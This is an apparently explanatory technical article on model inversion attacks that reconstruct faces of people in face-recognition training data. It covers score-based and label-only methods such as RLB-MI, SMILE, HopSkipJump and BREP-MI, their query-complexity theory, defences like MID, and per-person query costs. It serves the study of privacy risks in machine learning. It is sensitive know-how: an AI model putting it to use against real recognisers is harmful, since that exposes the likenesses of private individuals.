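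One person accounts for about two percentage points, so SMILE and RLB-MI are effectively tied on three of the six models. SMILE does clearly better on the two CASIA models and worse on VGG16BN. Its main advantage on the other models is that it needs far fewer queries.

RLB-MI's figures may also be too high. The evaluation model gave high confidence to some badly distorted reconstructions, particularly for the two VGGFace models. These seem to be adversarial examples that fool both the target model and the evaluation model. The tests with larger pictures and thousands of people were also much harder than those Han and colleagues had designed the attack for.

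The white-box attack performed far better on most models, though it is a more demanding comparison than KED-MI was in the 2023 tests. Access to confidence scores makes inversion possible on these models, but exact gradients still help considerably.

The ablations (tests that add or remove one part of the method) show how much the surrogate depends on careful training. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on private photographs for the InceptionV1 recogniser trained on VGGFace2, using 2,500 generated faces.

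| Training method | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|
| Match the full scores with one new final layer | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Use three final parts and encourage them to differ | 12.9% | 25.4% |
| Also train on the top label | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Also give more weight to people who rarely appear in the top ten | 21.8% | 36.5% |

With the FFHQ generator, the simplest method reached only 19.1% with 10,000 faces, so better training helped more than quadrupling the setup queries. Retraining the whole network instead of its last layer reduced the simplest surrogate's accuracy from 12.1% to 3.1%, because 2,500 images were too few and the network lost much of what it had learned about faces in general.

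Even the best of these surrogates misidentifies most photographs, so the final search on the real model matters. A defence called MID can disrupt that search by adding random noise while the model computes its answer. The search performed so badly on models with MID that the researchers left it out and used the surrogate's reconstructions directly. Attack accuracy on one such model was 14.3% with the CelebA generator, while a white-box attack still reached 93.9%.

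### When public and private images differ

The early experiments often split one dataset in two, training the target model on some people's photographs and the generator on other people's. No person appeared in both parts, but the photographs shared the same cropping, lighting and general style, which made the attacker's task easier.

Han and colleagues repeated their tests with a generator trained on FFHQ. The table compares its attack accuracy on Face.evoLVe models with that of a generator trained on other people from the same dataset.

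| Private dataset | Attack | Generator from same dataset | Generator from FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig83 | RLB-MI | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| PubFig83 | KED-MI (white-box) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| FaceScrub | RLB-MI | 47.5% | 38.5% |
| FaceScrub | KED-MI (white-box) | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| CelebA | RLB-MI | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| CelebA | KED-MI (white-box) | 74.1% | 42.7% |

The white-box attack lost about as much as the score-based one, so the problem lies mainly with the generator, not the quality of the attacker's gradient. The researchers suggest differences in cropping, age, gender, lighting and background as possible causes, but didn't test these separately.

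In SMILE's experiments with the same InceptionV1 surrogates as above, switching from CelebA to FFHQ raised attack accuracy on all six models, in the most extreme case from 41.5% to 89.8%. These findings are compatible because neither generator was trained on images from the target model's own dataset. Photographs from the same source are best for an attacker, but if none are available, a more varied collection seems to be the next best choice.

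The generator doesn't have to match the private data perfectly. An and colleagues obtained recognisable likenesses with a generator trained on painted portraits. However, when they used a cat generator against a model that recognised cats and tigers, the reconstructed tigers had the right fur patterns but still looked partly like cats. More precise scores would not have fixed this, because the generator had never learned to generate tigers.

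Newer work still relies heavily on this approach. In 2026, Smith and colleagues ran their white-box tests with an FFHQ generator whose training faces didn't include the people they attacked. *DiffMI* (2025) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. It ranks candidate latent vectors by how closely the target model's internal description of each face matches that of the target person, using one query per candidate. It then continues from several of the best, because the top candidate doesn't always give the best final result. DiffMI starts with a description of the person's face instead of just a class name, so its success rates aren't comparable with SMILE's. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) used score queries to impersonate people on open-source and commercial face-verification systems, even at strict acceptance thresholds.

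*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* tests RLB-MI more directly, and on palm prints and irises as well as faces. A reconstruction counts as successful only if both the target model and an independent evaluator identify it as the intended person. RLB-MI succeeded for 57.9% of faces, 54.0% of palm prints and 90.7% of irises. The palm and iris images available to the attacker came from other people in the same collections, which probably helped the attack.

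The attack also worked on models compressed by rounding each parameter and internal value to four bits. Its success rate on faces fell only slightly, to 53.6%. On irises it fell to 34.0%, but compression also cut the iris recogniser's accuracy from 95.2% to 21.3%. On palm prints, the success rate was 28.0% at six bits and 32.0% at four bits, although the recogniser's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 60.1%.

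## What a single label reveals about direction

The searches described so far rely on a confidence score that rises slightly as the guess improves. A label stays the same across large regions of the input space and changes only at a decision boundary, so an attacker with label-only access usually gets the same answer whether a change helped or hurt. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason label-only attacks are hard, since they have to search within a narrow region around the boundary.

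### Most probes change nothing

At the toy classifier's starting point, x = 0, no probe shorter than 4 changes the label. A step of 3.9 along w, the best possible direction, raises the score from 0.018 to 0.475, but the label is still "other". An attacker who computes differences between labels instead of scores gets zero from every probe shorter than 4, and so has no direction to follow.

A random probe longer than 4 usually fails too, because it moves the guess by about 10σ but typically changes s by only about σ.

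| Probe size σ | Distance moved | Chance that the label becomes "target" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 in 10^16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 in 6 |

The toy classifier accepts numbers of any size, so an attacker could send very wide probes. This rarely works with images, because pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and random changes nearly as large as that range turn a photograph into noise.

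### How much information one answer can contain

A label with K possible values can distinguish at most K cases, so it contains at most log₂ K bits. That limit is 1 bit for the toy classifier, 2 bits for the recogniser with four people and just under 10 bits for one with 1,000 people.

The amount of information a label provides depends on how predictable it is. If the attacker expects label k with probability qₖ, the label provides −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ bits on average. This reaches its maximum, log₂ K, only if all K labels are equally likely, and it is zero if the attacker already knows the label. A probe from x = 0 with σ = 1 provides about 0.0005 bits, so the attacker would need about 1,900 such probes to gain one bit.

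Counting bits gives a minimum number of queries. If each of the 100 entries of w is either 0.1 or −0.1, there are 2^100 possibilities, and identifying the right one takes at least 100 two-way answers. An attacker may need more, because there may be no queries that divide the remaining possibilities evenly.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives an example where a learner needs far more queries than the number of bits it is trying to learn. Suppose a classifier labels every point on a circle "positive" except those in one small slice, which could be any of 1,000 slices. Ten bits are enough to name the slice. But each query tests only one slice, and the answer is nearly always "positive", which rules out only that slice. The learner therefore needs about 500 queries for an even chance of finding the right one. If the slice were a quarter of the circle, a few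 random queries would hit it, and a binary search would quickly find its two ends.

The bound can also be too strict, because an attacker may not need all the information. An attacker who gets 90 of the 100 signs right is already within 37° of w. With 1,000 people, much of the information in a label is about people other than the target.

### Finding the boundary by bisection

Near the boundary, the attacker can no longer predict the answers. To get there, the attacker needs one input that the model assigns to the target class and one that it doesn't, and then

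1. queries the point halfway between them;
2. replaces the inside input with this point if the label is "target", or the outside input if it isn't;
3. repeats this until the two inputs are close enough together.

Each query halves the distance, so reducing it from D to τ takes log₂(D/τ) queries, rounded up. Suppose the attacker has sent wide probes with σ = 2 and, after about 44 queries, found one labelled "target" at a distance of about 20 from the starting point. Eleven halvings reduce this distance to just under 0.01, and making it ten times smaller takes only three or four more.

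When a model recognises many people, the line from a photograph of Ana to one of Dev may pass through a region that the model labels "Ben". Bisection still works, because it treats every label except "Dev" as outside Dev's region. It ends at a point on the edge of that region, although the line may also cross the edge elsewhere.

Small probes from this point are informative, as they were at the edge of a rounding step. Raising one entry of the inside input by 0.1 changes the label to "other" if the matching entry of w is negative and leaves it unchanged if it is positive. After 100 such queries, the attacker knows the sign of every entry of w. The whole attack takes about 155 queries, compared with 200 for central differences of exact scores and 101 for forward differences.

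Labels work this well here only because the attacker knows that all the entries of w have the same magnitude. If the magnitudes differ, knowing the sign of each entry is not enough to determine the direction of w.

### Averaging random probes

The random-direction method can also find w when the sizes of its entries are unknown. The attacker starts at a point on the boundary, adds a random list σu and multiplies u by y, which is +1 if the label is "target" and −1 if it isn't. The estimate is the average over N probes:

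g = (1/N) Σ yⱼuⱼ, summed over j = 1 to N

To see why this points along w, split each u into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it, u = aw + r, where a = w·u. On the boundary s is zero, so s at the probe is σa, and y is simply the sign of a. Multiplying gives

yu = |a|w + yr

The first part always points along w, and never against it. For standard normal probes, the average of |a| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The perpendicular part r is independent of a and as likely to point one way as the other, so it averages to zero. Therefore

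E[yu] = √(2/π) w

Doubling the score s everywhere would leave every label unchanged, so labels can provide the direction of the gradient but not its size. An attacker has to choose the length of each step in some other way.

### Why scores need fewer probes

With exact scores, the attacker can calculate s at each probe and multiply u by a instead of by the sign of a. This gives a²w + ar, which averages to w.

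After N probes, the sideways error has a length of about √(99/N) with either method, because a and y both have an average square of 1. The useful part, along w, has length 1 with scores but only √(2/π) with labels. To make the error equally small relative to the useful part, the attacker needs π/2 (about 1.57) times as many probes with labels as with scores. The same factor applies to hill climbing, which also uses only the sign of each change.

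| Random probes | Angle from w with scores | Angle from w with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45° | 51° |
| 1,000 | 17° | 22° |
| 10,000 | 6° | 7° |

Each probe takes one query in both columns, since the attacker needs the score at the central point only once. If the score is curved, an attacker might prefer to send probes in opposite pairs, which would take two queries per direction.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived a similar result for random directions at right angles to one another. If γ is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, then with q directions in d dimensions and only the signs of the changes,

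E[γ²] = (1/d)(2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With exact differences, the corresponding value is q/d, so the ratio again approaches π/2 as q grows. Exact differences recover the gradient perfectly once q reaches d. In 100 dimensions, 100 signs still leave an error of about 37°.

The factor of 1.57 applies only when both attackers average random probes. Noiseless scores give the exact gradient of a linear model in d + 1 queries. Labels cannot match this, because n two-way answers have at most 2^n possible outcomes, too few to single out one list of real numbers. Recording each of 100 entries to ten bits takes 1,000 bits, and so at least 1,000 label queries, compared with 101 score queries. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) gives the general form of this limit, which is that learning a linear classifier to within an error rate of ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) label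 queries.

Ma and colleagues also show a less obvious drawback of seeing only signs. Their attack adds a direction taken from a surrogate model to the random ones. If that direction matched the gradient exactly, the random directions would all be perpendicular to the gradient and add only noise, but each one's sign would still count as much as the correct direction's. With 200 directions in total, the estimate would be about 86° away from the gradient.

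They address this by using bisection to measure how far away the boundary lies along the surrogate's direction. This turns several labels into one distance, so the attack can give a good direction more weight. Because bisection takes more queries per direction, they use it only for the surrogate's directions and one combined random direction.

### Slightly away from the boundary

Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary. If the guess is a little inside the target class, more than half the probes are labeled "target". The attacker can correct for this by subtracting the average y from each y before multiplying by u.

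The effect of the remaining distance depends on its size relative to the probe size. The next table extends the calculation for the toy classifier, and its last column shows how many label probes are as good as one exact score probe.

| Distance from boundary, divided by σ | Probes with the rarer label | Label probes per score probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.57 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.6 |
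| 3 | 0.13% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1,770 |

At a distance of 2σ, the correction reduces the number of label probes from 86 to 7.6. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the distance is 4σ. Almost every probe there returns the same label, so the probes provide little information and the correction can't add any. At the same point with σ = 0.1, the distance is 40σ and no realistic number of probes would help.

Larger probes make labels more informative on the toy classifier because its boundary is flat. A neural network's boundary bends, so a large probe may cross a part of it that is angled differently. The attacker therefore wants to get close to the boundary first and then use small probes.

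### Comparisons in optimisation theory

When the current guess is on the boundary, its margin is zero, so a probe's label shows whether the margin at the probe is higher or lower than at the guess. Optimisation researchers have studied how well a search can do with only comparisons of this kind.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied an algorithm that can query any two points to find which has the lower function value, with some chance of a wrong answer. They assumed the function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl, and that its slope changes at a limited rate. Their algorithm picks one input variable at random, searches along it using comparisons, then picks another. It repeats doubtful comparisons until the answer is very likely to be right.

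The paper compares this method with an algorithm that sees the function values with Gaussian noise added. After T queries in n dimensions, the worst-case error in both settings is at least proportional to √(n/T). The comparison method's error is n√(n/T), apart from logarithmic factors, so it falls at the best possible rate as T grows but may be up to n times larger than necessary. In both settings, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. Noise can therefore remove much of the advantage of seeing the values.

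Minimizing smooth convex functions that need not be strongly convex had seemed to take far more queries with comparisons than with exact values. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) largely closed that gap. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by A = LR²/ε, where L limits how fast the slope changes, R is the distance from the start to the best point and ε is the error allowed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exact values take d√A queries, while the best earlier comparison methods took either dA or d². For d = 1,000 and A = 10,000, that means about 100,000 queries with exact values and 1 million with the better earlier comparison method.

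Richtárik and Mahran proved that d√A queries, apart from logarithmic factors, are also enough when each query only compares two function values. Fast methods normally use the length of the gradient to set their steps, but comparisons don't reveal that length. The new method uses comparisons to estimate only the gradient's direction, find the lowest point along it, and then search a plane that also contains the accumulated earlier directions. When A is between 32 and d², no comparison method can do much better, because comparisons can be computed from exact function values, and even methods that use exact values need that many queries.

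Comparisons can determine a gradient's direction precisely without averaging huge numbers of random probes. According to *On quasi-convex smooth optimization problems by a comparison oracle* (2024), on the order of n log(n/δ) comparisons are enough to find the direction to precision δ in n dimensions, for any smooth function whose gradient isn't too small. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) treats each comparison as a one-bit measurement of the gradient and reconstructs the gradient using one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from only the signs of its measurements.

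Labels are still less useful than scores in parts of the search. The theory assumes that an algorithm can compare any two points, and an attacker with scores can do that at any stage. A label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so if two guesses are both labelled "other", the attacker can't tell which is closer to Dev.

*Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) studies learners that can ask for an example's label and also ask which of two examples lies closer to the boundary. For linear classifiers, such a learner can work out the labels of n examples with about log n queries, exponentially fewer than with labels alone. This result requires extra assumptions, such as a wide gap between the classes. Without them, the worst case still takes on the order of n queries.

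### Learning a linear classifier from labels

Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* what an attacker can learn from real labels without comparisons. They studied spammers trying to get messages past a filter. The attacker can submit any input, has one example from each class and knows that the classifier is linear.

Their method begins with the input from one class and changes its features, one at a time, to match the other. At some point the label flips, and the feature just changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker bisects on that feature to get close to the boundary, steps back by a known amount, and then changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips. A feature with a larger weight flips the label after a smaller change, so the size of that change gives its weight relative to the first feature's. The attacker can find every weight to within a factor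 of 1 + ε, and the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights.

For 100 features and an accuracy of 1%, the line searches take around 15 queries per feature, or 1,500 in total. Averaging random label probes would take about 1.5 million queries to reach the same accuracy. The line searches need so few because a linear boundary is flat and the attacker can change a feature by any amount. Neither is true of a neural network that accepts images, and an attacker may not be able to reach its boundary by changing one pixel.

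Inputs that can't change gradually are harder to attack, because the attacker can't bisect and has to find a combination of features right next to the boundary. Lowd and Meek showed that if every feature is either present or absent, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Even so, if every change counts equally, a spammer can efficiently find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

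### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combined bisection with random label probes to attack neural networks. The attack makes adversarial examples, so it starts with an image in the desired class and tries to bring it as close as possible to an original photograph. In each round, it

1. uses bisection between the current image and the original to reach the boundary;
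2. sends random probes from there, 100 in the first round and more later, and averages them to estimate the direction into the desired class;
3. takes a step in that direction, halving its length until the label is the desired one.

The bisection locates the boundary very precisely. With the recommended settings, this takes about 26 queries in the first round for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. The precision lets the attack use small probes, and at that scale the boundary is nearly flat.

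Chen and colleagues proved that the direction estimate is correct on average as the probes become very small, if the guess is on the boundary and the margin's slope changes at a limited rate. A single estimate from a finite number of probes may still be inaccurate. They also proved, but only for two classes and with exact gradients, that the search converges to a point where small movements along the boundary no longer help. This may not be the closest point to the original.

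With 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions, the estimated direction is about 89° from the true one. This is barely better than random, but can be enough to make an adversarial example. With the same 100 probes in a generator's 512-dimensional latent space, the angle would be about 70°. Label-only inversion therefore benefits from a generator at least as much as score-based inversion does.

The earlier Boundary Attack took random steps and discarded those that left the desired class. HopSkipJump also uses the failed probes, since they show which directions to avoid. The table gives the median distance from the original photograph (lower is better) for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

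| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, chosen class | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen class | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong class | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

These results come from 100 photographs. A white-box attack aiming for a chosen class achieved an average distance of 0.96. HopSkipJump came close to that distance with 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong class counted as success, but not within 25,000 queries when it had to reach a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller pictures, it matched white-box results for a chosen class with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

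Aiming for a chosen class is harder partly because far fewer images qualify. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting image also makes it harder. They picked an arbitrary photograph from the chosen class, and the search may have got stuck near it.

### The first input in the target class

Bisection needs a starting input that the model assigns to the target class. Lowd and Meek assume the attacker has one. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the test photographs, Ma and colleagues took theirs from the training set, and the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues also starts with an image of the target class. This is reasonable for adversarial examples, but an inversion attacker has no photograph of the target person to start from.

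As with truncated scores, the alternative is to submit inputs until one gets the target label. If a share p of them belongs to the target class, this takes 1/p queries on average, and about three times as many for a 95% chance of success. For the toy classifier with standard normal inputs, the average is 31,600 queries. Finding the boundary and all the signs of w then takes little more than 100, so nearly all the queries are used to find the first input. An attacker with exact scores doesn't need this search.

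Diakonikolas and colleagues found the same division for linear classifiers in general. Their algorithm needs about 1/p queries to find its first example of the rarer class, unless that class is too rare to affect the required accuracy. It then needs a number of further queries proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. Given a few random examples of the rarer class, it can skip the initial search. The researchers note that a learner could also find examples quickly by querying extremely distant points, like the widest probes in the toy example, but that even a tiny amount of label noise can make this useless.

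Their results also show why it matters that the attacker can construct new inputs. A learner that can only choose from an existing collection of random examples needs about d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors, or around 3 million for the toy classifier. Random examples in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so finding one example of the rarer class does little to help find the next. The learner has to find about d of them before their average points clearly towards w. An attacker who can construct inputs needs only one such example, because it can then use bisection and small probes to find the direction of w.

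For faces, a generator can supply the inputs. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) sample images from a generator until the model gives one the target label, then move away from the decision boundary. They note that this first image is almost never a good likeness. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the model matched no generated faces to many of the people, so even a poor likeness of them may be hard to find.

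## Inversion by moving away from the decision boundary

An input on the decision boundary is a poor example of the target class. In the toy classifier, it scores exactly 0.5 for "target", the same as for "other". With 1,000 people, it can score much lower, because at the edge of Dev's region his score only has to tie with one other person's. If all the scores are nearly equal, Dev's could be little more than 0.001. HopSkipJump returns to the boundary in every round because it searches for an image close to a given photograph. An inversion attacker has no such photograph and needs to move further into the target's region.

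Labels give little guidance well inside Dev's region, because the model still returns "Dev" after small changes to the image. BREP-MI (Boundary-Repelling Model Inversion), the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, therefore tries larger changes as it moves inwards, so that some still cross the boundary. It then moves away from the ones that crossed.

### When the middle of a class is not typical

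The attack assumes that an input represents its class better the farther it is from the class's boundary. Kahla and colleagues state the goal as

z* = arg max m(z), over all latent vectors z

where m(z) is the margin of the generated image G(z). The attacker can't see the margin, so the attack looks for a latent vector with as much room around it as possible.

This is reasonable for the toy classifier, where the distance from the boundary equals the margin, and experiments also give it some support. GMI, an early white-box attack, raises the score of one image without checking its neighbours. It reached 32% attack accuracy on CelebA, while BREP-MI reached 75.67% with the same generator and much less information. Kahla and colleagues think GMI often gets stuck on a narrow peak, where one image scores highly but similar images do not.

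The assumption that images farther from the decision boundary are better likenesses can fail even in one dimension. Suppose a recogniser places faces along a line and assigns each one to the nearest person, with Ana's photographs at 0, Dev's at 2 and Ben's at 20. Dev's region runs from 1 to 11. The point in it farthest from both boundaries is 6, which is 4 away from Dev's photographs. The boundary with Ana is only 1 away from them, so an image there would be a better likeness of Dev. Ben's region has no farthest point, because it extends without limit beyond 11.

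With more dimensions, an input can also change in ways that the model ignores. In the toy classifier, the input can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score or its distance from the boundary. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) exploits this by altering an image until it shows something else while the classifier's label stays the same. The paper also does this by changing StyleGAN's latent vectors, so searching with a generator doesn't remove the problem.

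Kahla and colleagues found such regions in a test on handwritten digits. They trained the generator on the digits 5 to 9 and attacked a model that recognised 0 to 4. The first images that the model labelled "2" and "3" were noise, so both classes included inputs far from any real digit. Moving away from the boundary turned the noise into a recognisable 3, but the attack failed for the 2.

### The search, step by step

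For each target, BREP-MI

1. samples latent vectors until the model gives one of the generated images the target label;
2. draws 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around that latent vector, generates an image from each and queries the model;
3. if all 32 images get the target label, saves the current vector as the best so far and multiplies the radius by 1.3;
4. otherwise, moves the vector away from the points with other labels, but cancels the move if the new image loses the target label;
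5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with the current vector and radius, and stops after 1,000 failed attempts at one radius.

The result is the last saved vector, which is the centre of the largest sphere that passed.

A sphere can pass even if part of it lies outside the class. If 5% of its surface is outside, all 32 points still land inside about one time in five, and the attack can try up to 1,000 times. In the toy classifier, a sphere of radius 5 centred on an input 1 away from the boundary passes about half the time. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length 5 typically moves the input only 0.5 towards or away from the boundary, so few points cross it. The radius therefore measures how far the attacker can usually move in a random direction before the label changes, which can be much more than the distance to the nearest boundary.

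### Using the points that fall outside

The attack estimates a direction from the labels on the sphere:

g = (1/N) Σ Φ(z + Ruⱼ) uⱼ, summed over j = 1 to N

Here N is 32, R is the radius and each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1. Φ is 0 if the image gets the target label and −1 if it doesn't. The vector then moves to z + αg, where α is the smaller of R/3 and 3. Until R reaches 9, a single point outside the target class moves the vector by only about 1% of R.

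This is the earlier label-based estimate with 0 in place of +1. The change doesn't affect the average direction, because random directions average to zero, but it changes the noise. Well inside a class, most points get the target label, and leaving them out removes the noise they would add. When 2.3% of the toy classifier's probes fall outside, this estimator takes about 7.8 label probes to match one exact score probe, compared with 86 if the inside points count as +1. On the boundary, leaving out the inside points doubles the number of label probes needed, from 1.57 to 3.1.

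A single estimate from 32 points is still very inaccurate. In the toy classifier's 100 dimensions, it is typically 70° to 80° away from w, so the attack relies on many short moves whose errors partly cancel. When Kahla and colleagues varied the number of points, making more moves with fewer points each worked slightly better for small query budgets, and using more points per move worked better for large ones.

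They also proved a theorem for linear classifiers. If θ is the angle between the average estimate and the gradient of the margin, then

cos θ ≥ 1 − O(m(z)²(d − 1)² / (δ²R²‖∇m(z)‖²))

where d is the number of latent numbers and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier, m(z)/‖∇m(z)‖ is the distance to the boundary. The bound therefore approaches 1, meaning perfect alignment, as the radius becomes large compared with that distance.

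For a single flat boundary, the average estimate is better than the theorem guarantees. The part of the sphere outside the class is a cap centred on the shortest path to the boundary, so the directions to its points average to the direction of that path. The estimate is therefore correct on average at any radius that reaches the boundary, whereas in 100 dimensions the theorem's bound is not useful until the radius is roughly 100 times the distance to the boundary. A larger radius helps on a linear model mainly because more points fall outside the class, which makes the estimate less noisy.

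On a curved boundary, a radius that is too large gives the wrong direction. In the example with faces on a line, suppose the guess is at 3. Probes with radius 3 land at 0, which the recogniser labels "Ana", and at 6, which it labels "Dev", so the guess moves towards 6. With radius 12, the probes land at −9 and 15. Both are outside Dev's region, so the two directions cancel and the attacker learns nothing about which boundary is closer.

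The bound for curved models includes this effect. If L limits how fast the gradient of the margin changes, m(z)² in the formula becomes

m(z)² + L²δ⁴R⁴ + 4m(z)Lδ²R²

After division by R², the first term shrinks as the radius R grows, the second grows and the third stays the same. The best radius is on the order of √(m(z)/L). It increases with the margin m(z), so it makes sense to start with a small sphere and enlarge it only as the guess moves inwards.

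### Results on face recognisers

Kahla and colleagues attacked recognisers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, 50 from PubFig83 and 200 from FaceScrub, using 64-by-64-pixel images. They targeted everyone in the two smaller sets and 300 people from CelebA. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, later repeated the tests to compare the attack with their own. The table shows BREP-MI's attack accuracy against FaceNet64, a face-recognition network. When the generator's training images came from the same dataset as the target model's, they showed different people.

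| Target model's data | Generator's data | Kahla and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 46.0% | 43.0% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 39.2% | 37.3% |

The effect of switching to FFHQ probably depends on how varied the original public images were. CelebA supplied photographs of 9,177 other people, but PubFig83 supplied photographs of only 33, too few for a generator to learn much about faces in general. FaceScrub supplied photographs of 330, and the two studies differ on whether FFHQ helped there.

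The attack also worked on other architectures. On CelebA, it reached 72.0% against IR152 and 63.3% against VGG16, and the repeat tests gave 71.5% and 57.4%. Larger images were harder, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 50.3% against a network that took 128-by-128-pixel images.

The noise-based defence MID reduced attack accuracy only by making the model much less accurate. In Kahla and colleagues' test on VGG16, a weak setting lowered the model's accuracy from 89% to 82% and left attack accuracy almost unchanged at 62%. A stronger setting cut attack accuracy to 34% and the model's accuracy to 66%.

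These figures depend on an evaluation classifier, which may accept images that don't look like the person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* tested this by showing reconstructions to Google's Gemini 2.0 model next to four real photographs and asking whether they showed the same person. In a setup based on BREP-MI, with VGG16 and CelebA, the evaluation classifier accepted 80.9% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 72.9%. The reported error rates imply that Gemini rejected about a quarter of the reconstructions that the classifier accepted. Gemini is also somewhat lenient, since it accepted 23% of the reconstructions that people had rejected in a separate check.

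Even so, most of the reconstructions seem to be real likenesses. The two judges differed by 8 percentage points here, compared with 25 for a white-box attack on the same kind of network and dataset. Requiring a whole neighbourhood to get the target label may exclude some misleading images that a gradient search would accept. This is only one comparison, though, and the classifier's 80.9% is well above the other published results for BREP-MI on VGG16, so the setups probably differed.

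### Accuracy at each radius

Kahla and colleagues also recorded how good the reconstructions were each time a sphere passed. The next table gives their results for FaceNet64 and CelebA, with percentages of people converted to counts. Iterations are counted from the start of the search, and the query column shows the number of iterations times 32.

| Radius | People who reached it | Average iterations | Queries | Attack accuracy |
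|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 300 | 37 | 1,200 | 23.0% |
| 2.60 | 300 | 63 | 2,000 | 30.3% |
| 3.38 | 300 | 103 | 3,300 | 45.0% |
| 4.39 | 300 | 157 | 5,000 | 56.0% |
| 5.71 | 300 | 231 | 7,400 | 63.7% |
| 7.43 | 300 | 336 | 10,800 | 71.7% |
| 9.65 | 291 | 503 | 16,100 | 77.7% |
| 12.55 | 213 | 747 | 23,900 | 80.3% |
| 16.31 | 61 | 940 | 30,100 | 70.5% |
| 21.21 | 5 | 1,122 | 35,900 | 60.0% |
| 27.57 | 2 | 694 | 22,200 | 50.0% |
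| 35.84 | 1 | 877 | 28,100 | 0.0% |

Every row of the table up to a radius of 7.43 covers the same 300 people, and accuracy more than triples across those rows. This is the best evidence for the assumption behind the attack, because the images improved as they moved away from the boundary. Images near the boundary can be poor, and even those that had passed the first sphere test succeeded only 23% of the time.

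The decline at the end is less certain. Only 61 people reached a radius of 16.31, and the last three rows contain five people or fewer. The rows also cover different groups, so the table doesn't show whether those 61 people's images got worse or had been less accurate all along.

Kahla and colleagues changed their explanation for the decline. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed it to bad direction estimates on large spheres, as their theorem for curved models would predict. In the final version, they note that the loss kept falling as the radius grew, and conclude that the search was overfitting to the target model by adding meaningless features. The later explanation fits the results better, because the target model accepted all the sampled points on these spheres while the evaluation classifier rejected more of the images at their centres.

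The generator may contribute to the problem. A latent vector of 100 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution usually has a length of about 10. Points on a sphere of radius 16.31 around it have a length of about 19, which almost never occurs in the generator's training. Unlike MIRROR, BREP-MI does not limit the latent numbers, so some images generated from a large sphere may not be proper faces. The target model still labels these images, and the labels guide the search.

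### Counting the queries

Kahla and colleagues report that a representative image takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries. This matches the table at radii of 7.43 and 9.65, where 336 and 503 iterations correspond to 10,800 and 16,100 queries. But 71% of the searches continued to a radius of 12.55, after an average of 23,900 queries. A good image therefore tends to appear within the reported range, but the complete attack takes many more queries.

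Most of the difference comes from the stopping rule. The attack ends only after 1,000 failed attempts at the same radius, which use 32,000 queries without improving the saved result. The numbers of people in the table suggest that an average search takes roughly 700 iterations to reach its final radius. With the 1,000 failures, the total is about 55,000 queries per person, or slightly more counting the query that checks each proposed move.

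Nguyen and colleagues counted 17.98 million queries for BREP-MI on this model, including those used to find the first image for each person. That is about 60,000 queries for each of 300 people, assuming one search per person. Their totals for four other models, two of them with defences, ranged from 18.06 to 18.39 million. The totals probably vary so little because the same stopping rule accounts for more than half of the queries in every case. At $0.001 per call, the complete attack costs about $60 per person, compared with $10 to $16 for the reported range.

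Stopping every search on CelebA earlier, at a radius of 7.43, would have used about a fifth of the queries and lowered attack accuracy from 75.7% to 71.7%. But an attacker can't choose the best radius this way without real photographs of the targets or an evaluation classifier. Attacking a model trained on public faces might give a rough estimate, but the best radius could differ between models. Lowering the limit on failed attempts would be easier, though it might end some searches just before a larger sphere would have passed.

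### Finding the first face

The range of 10,000 to 16,000 queries also leaves out the search for a starting image. This search probably took few queries on CelebA, since the rest of the attack used an estimated 55,000 of the 60,000. The attack found a starting image for all 300 targets, helped by a generator trained on the same dataset and a model covering only 1,000 people.

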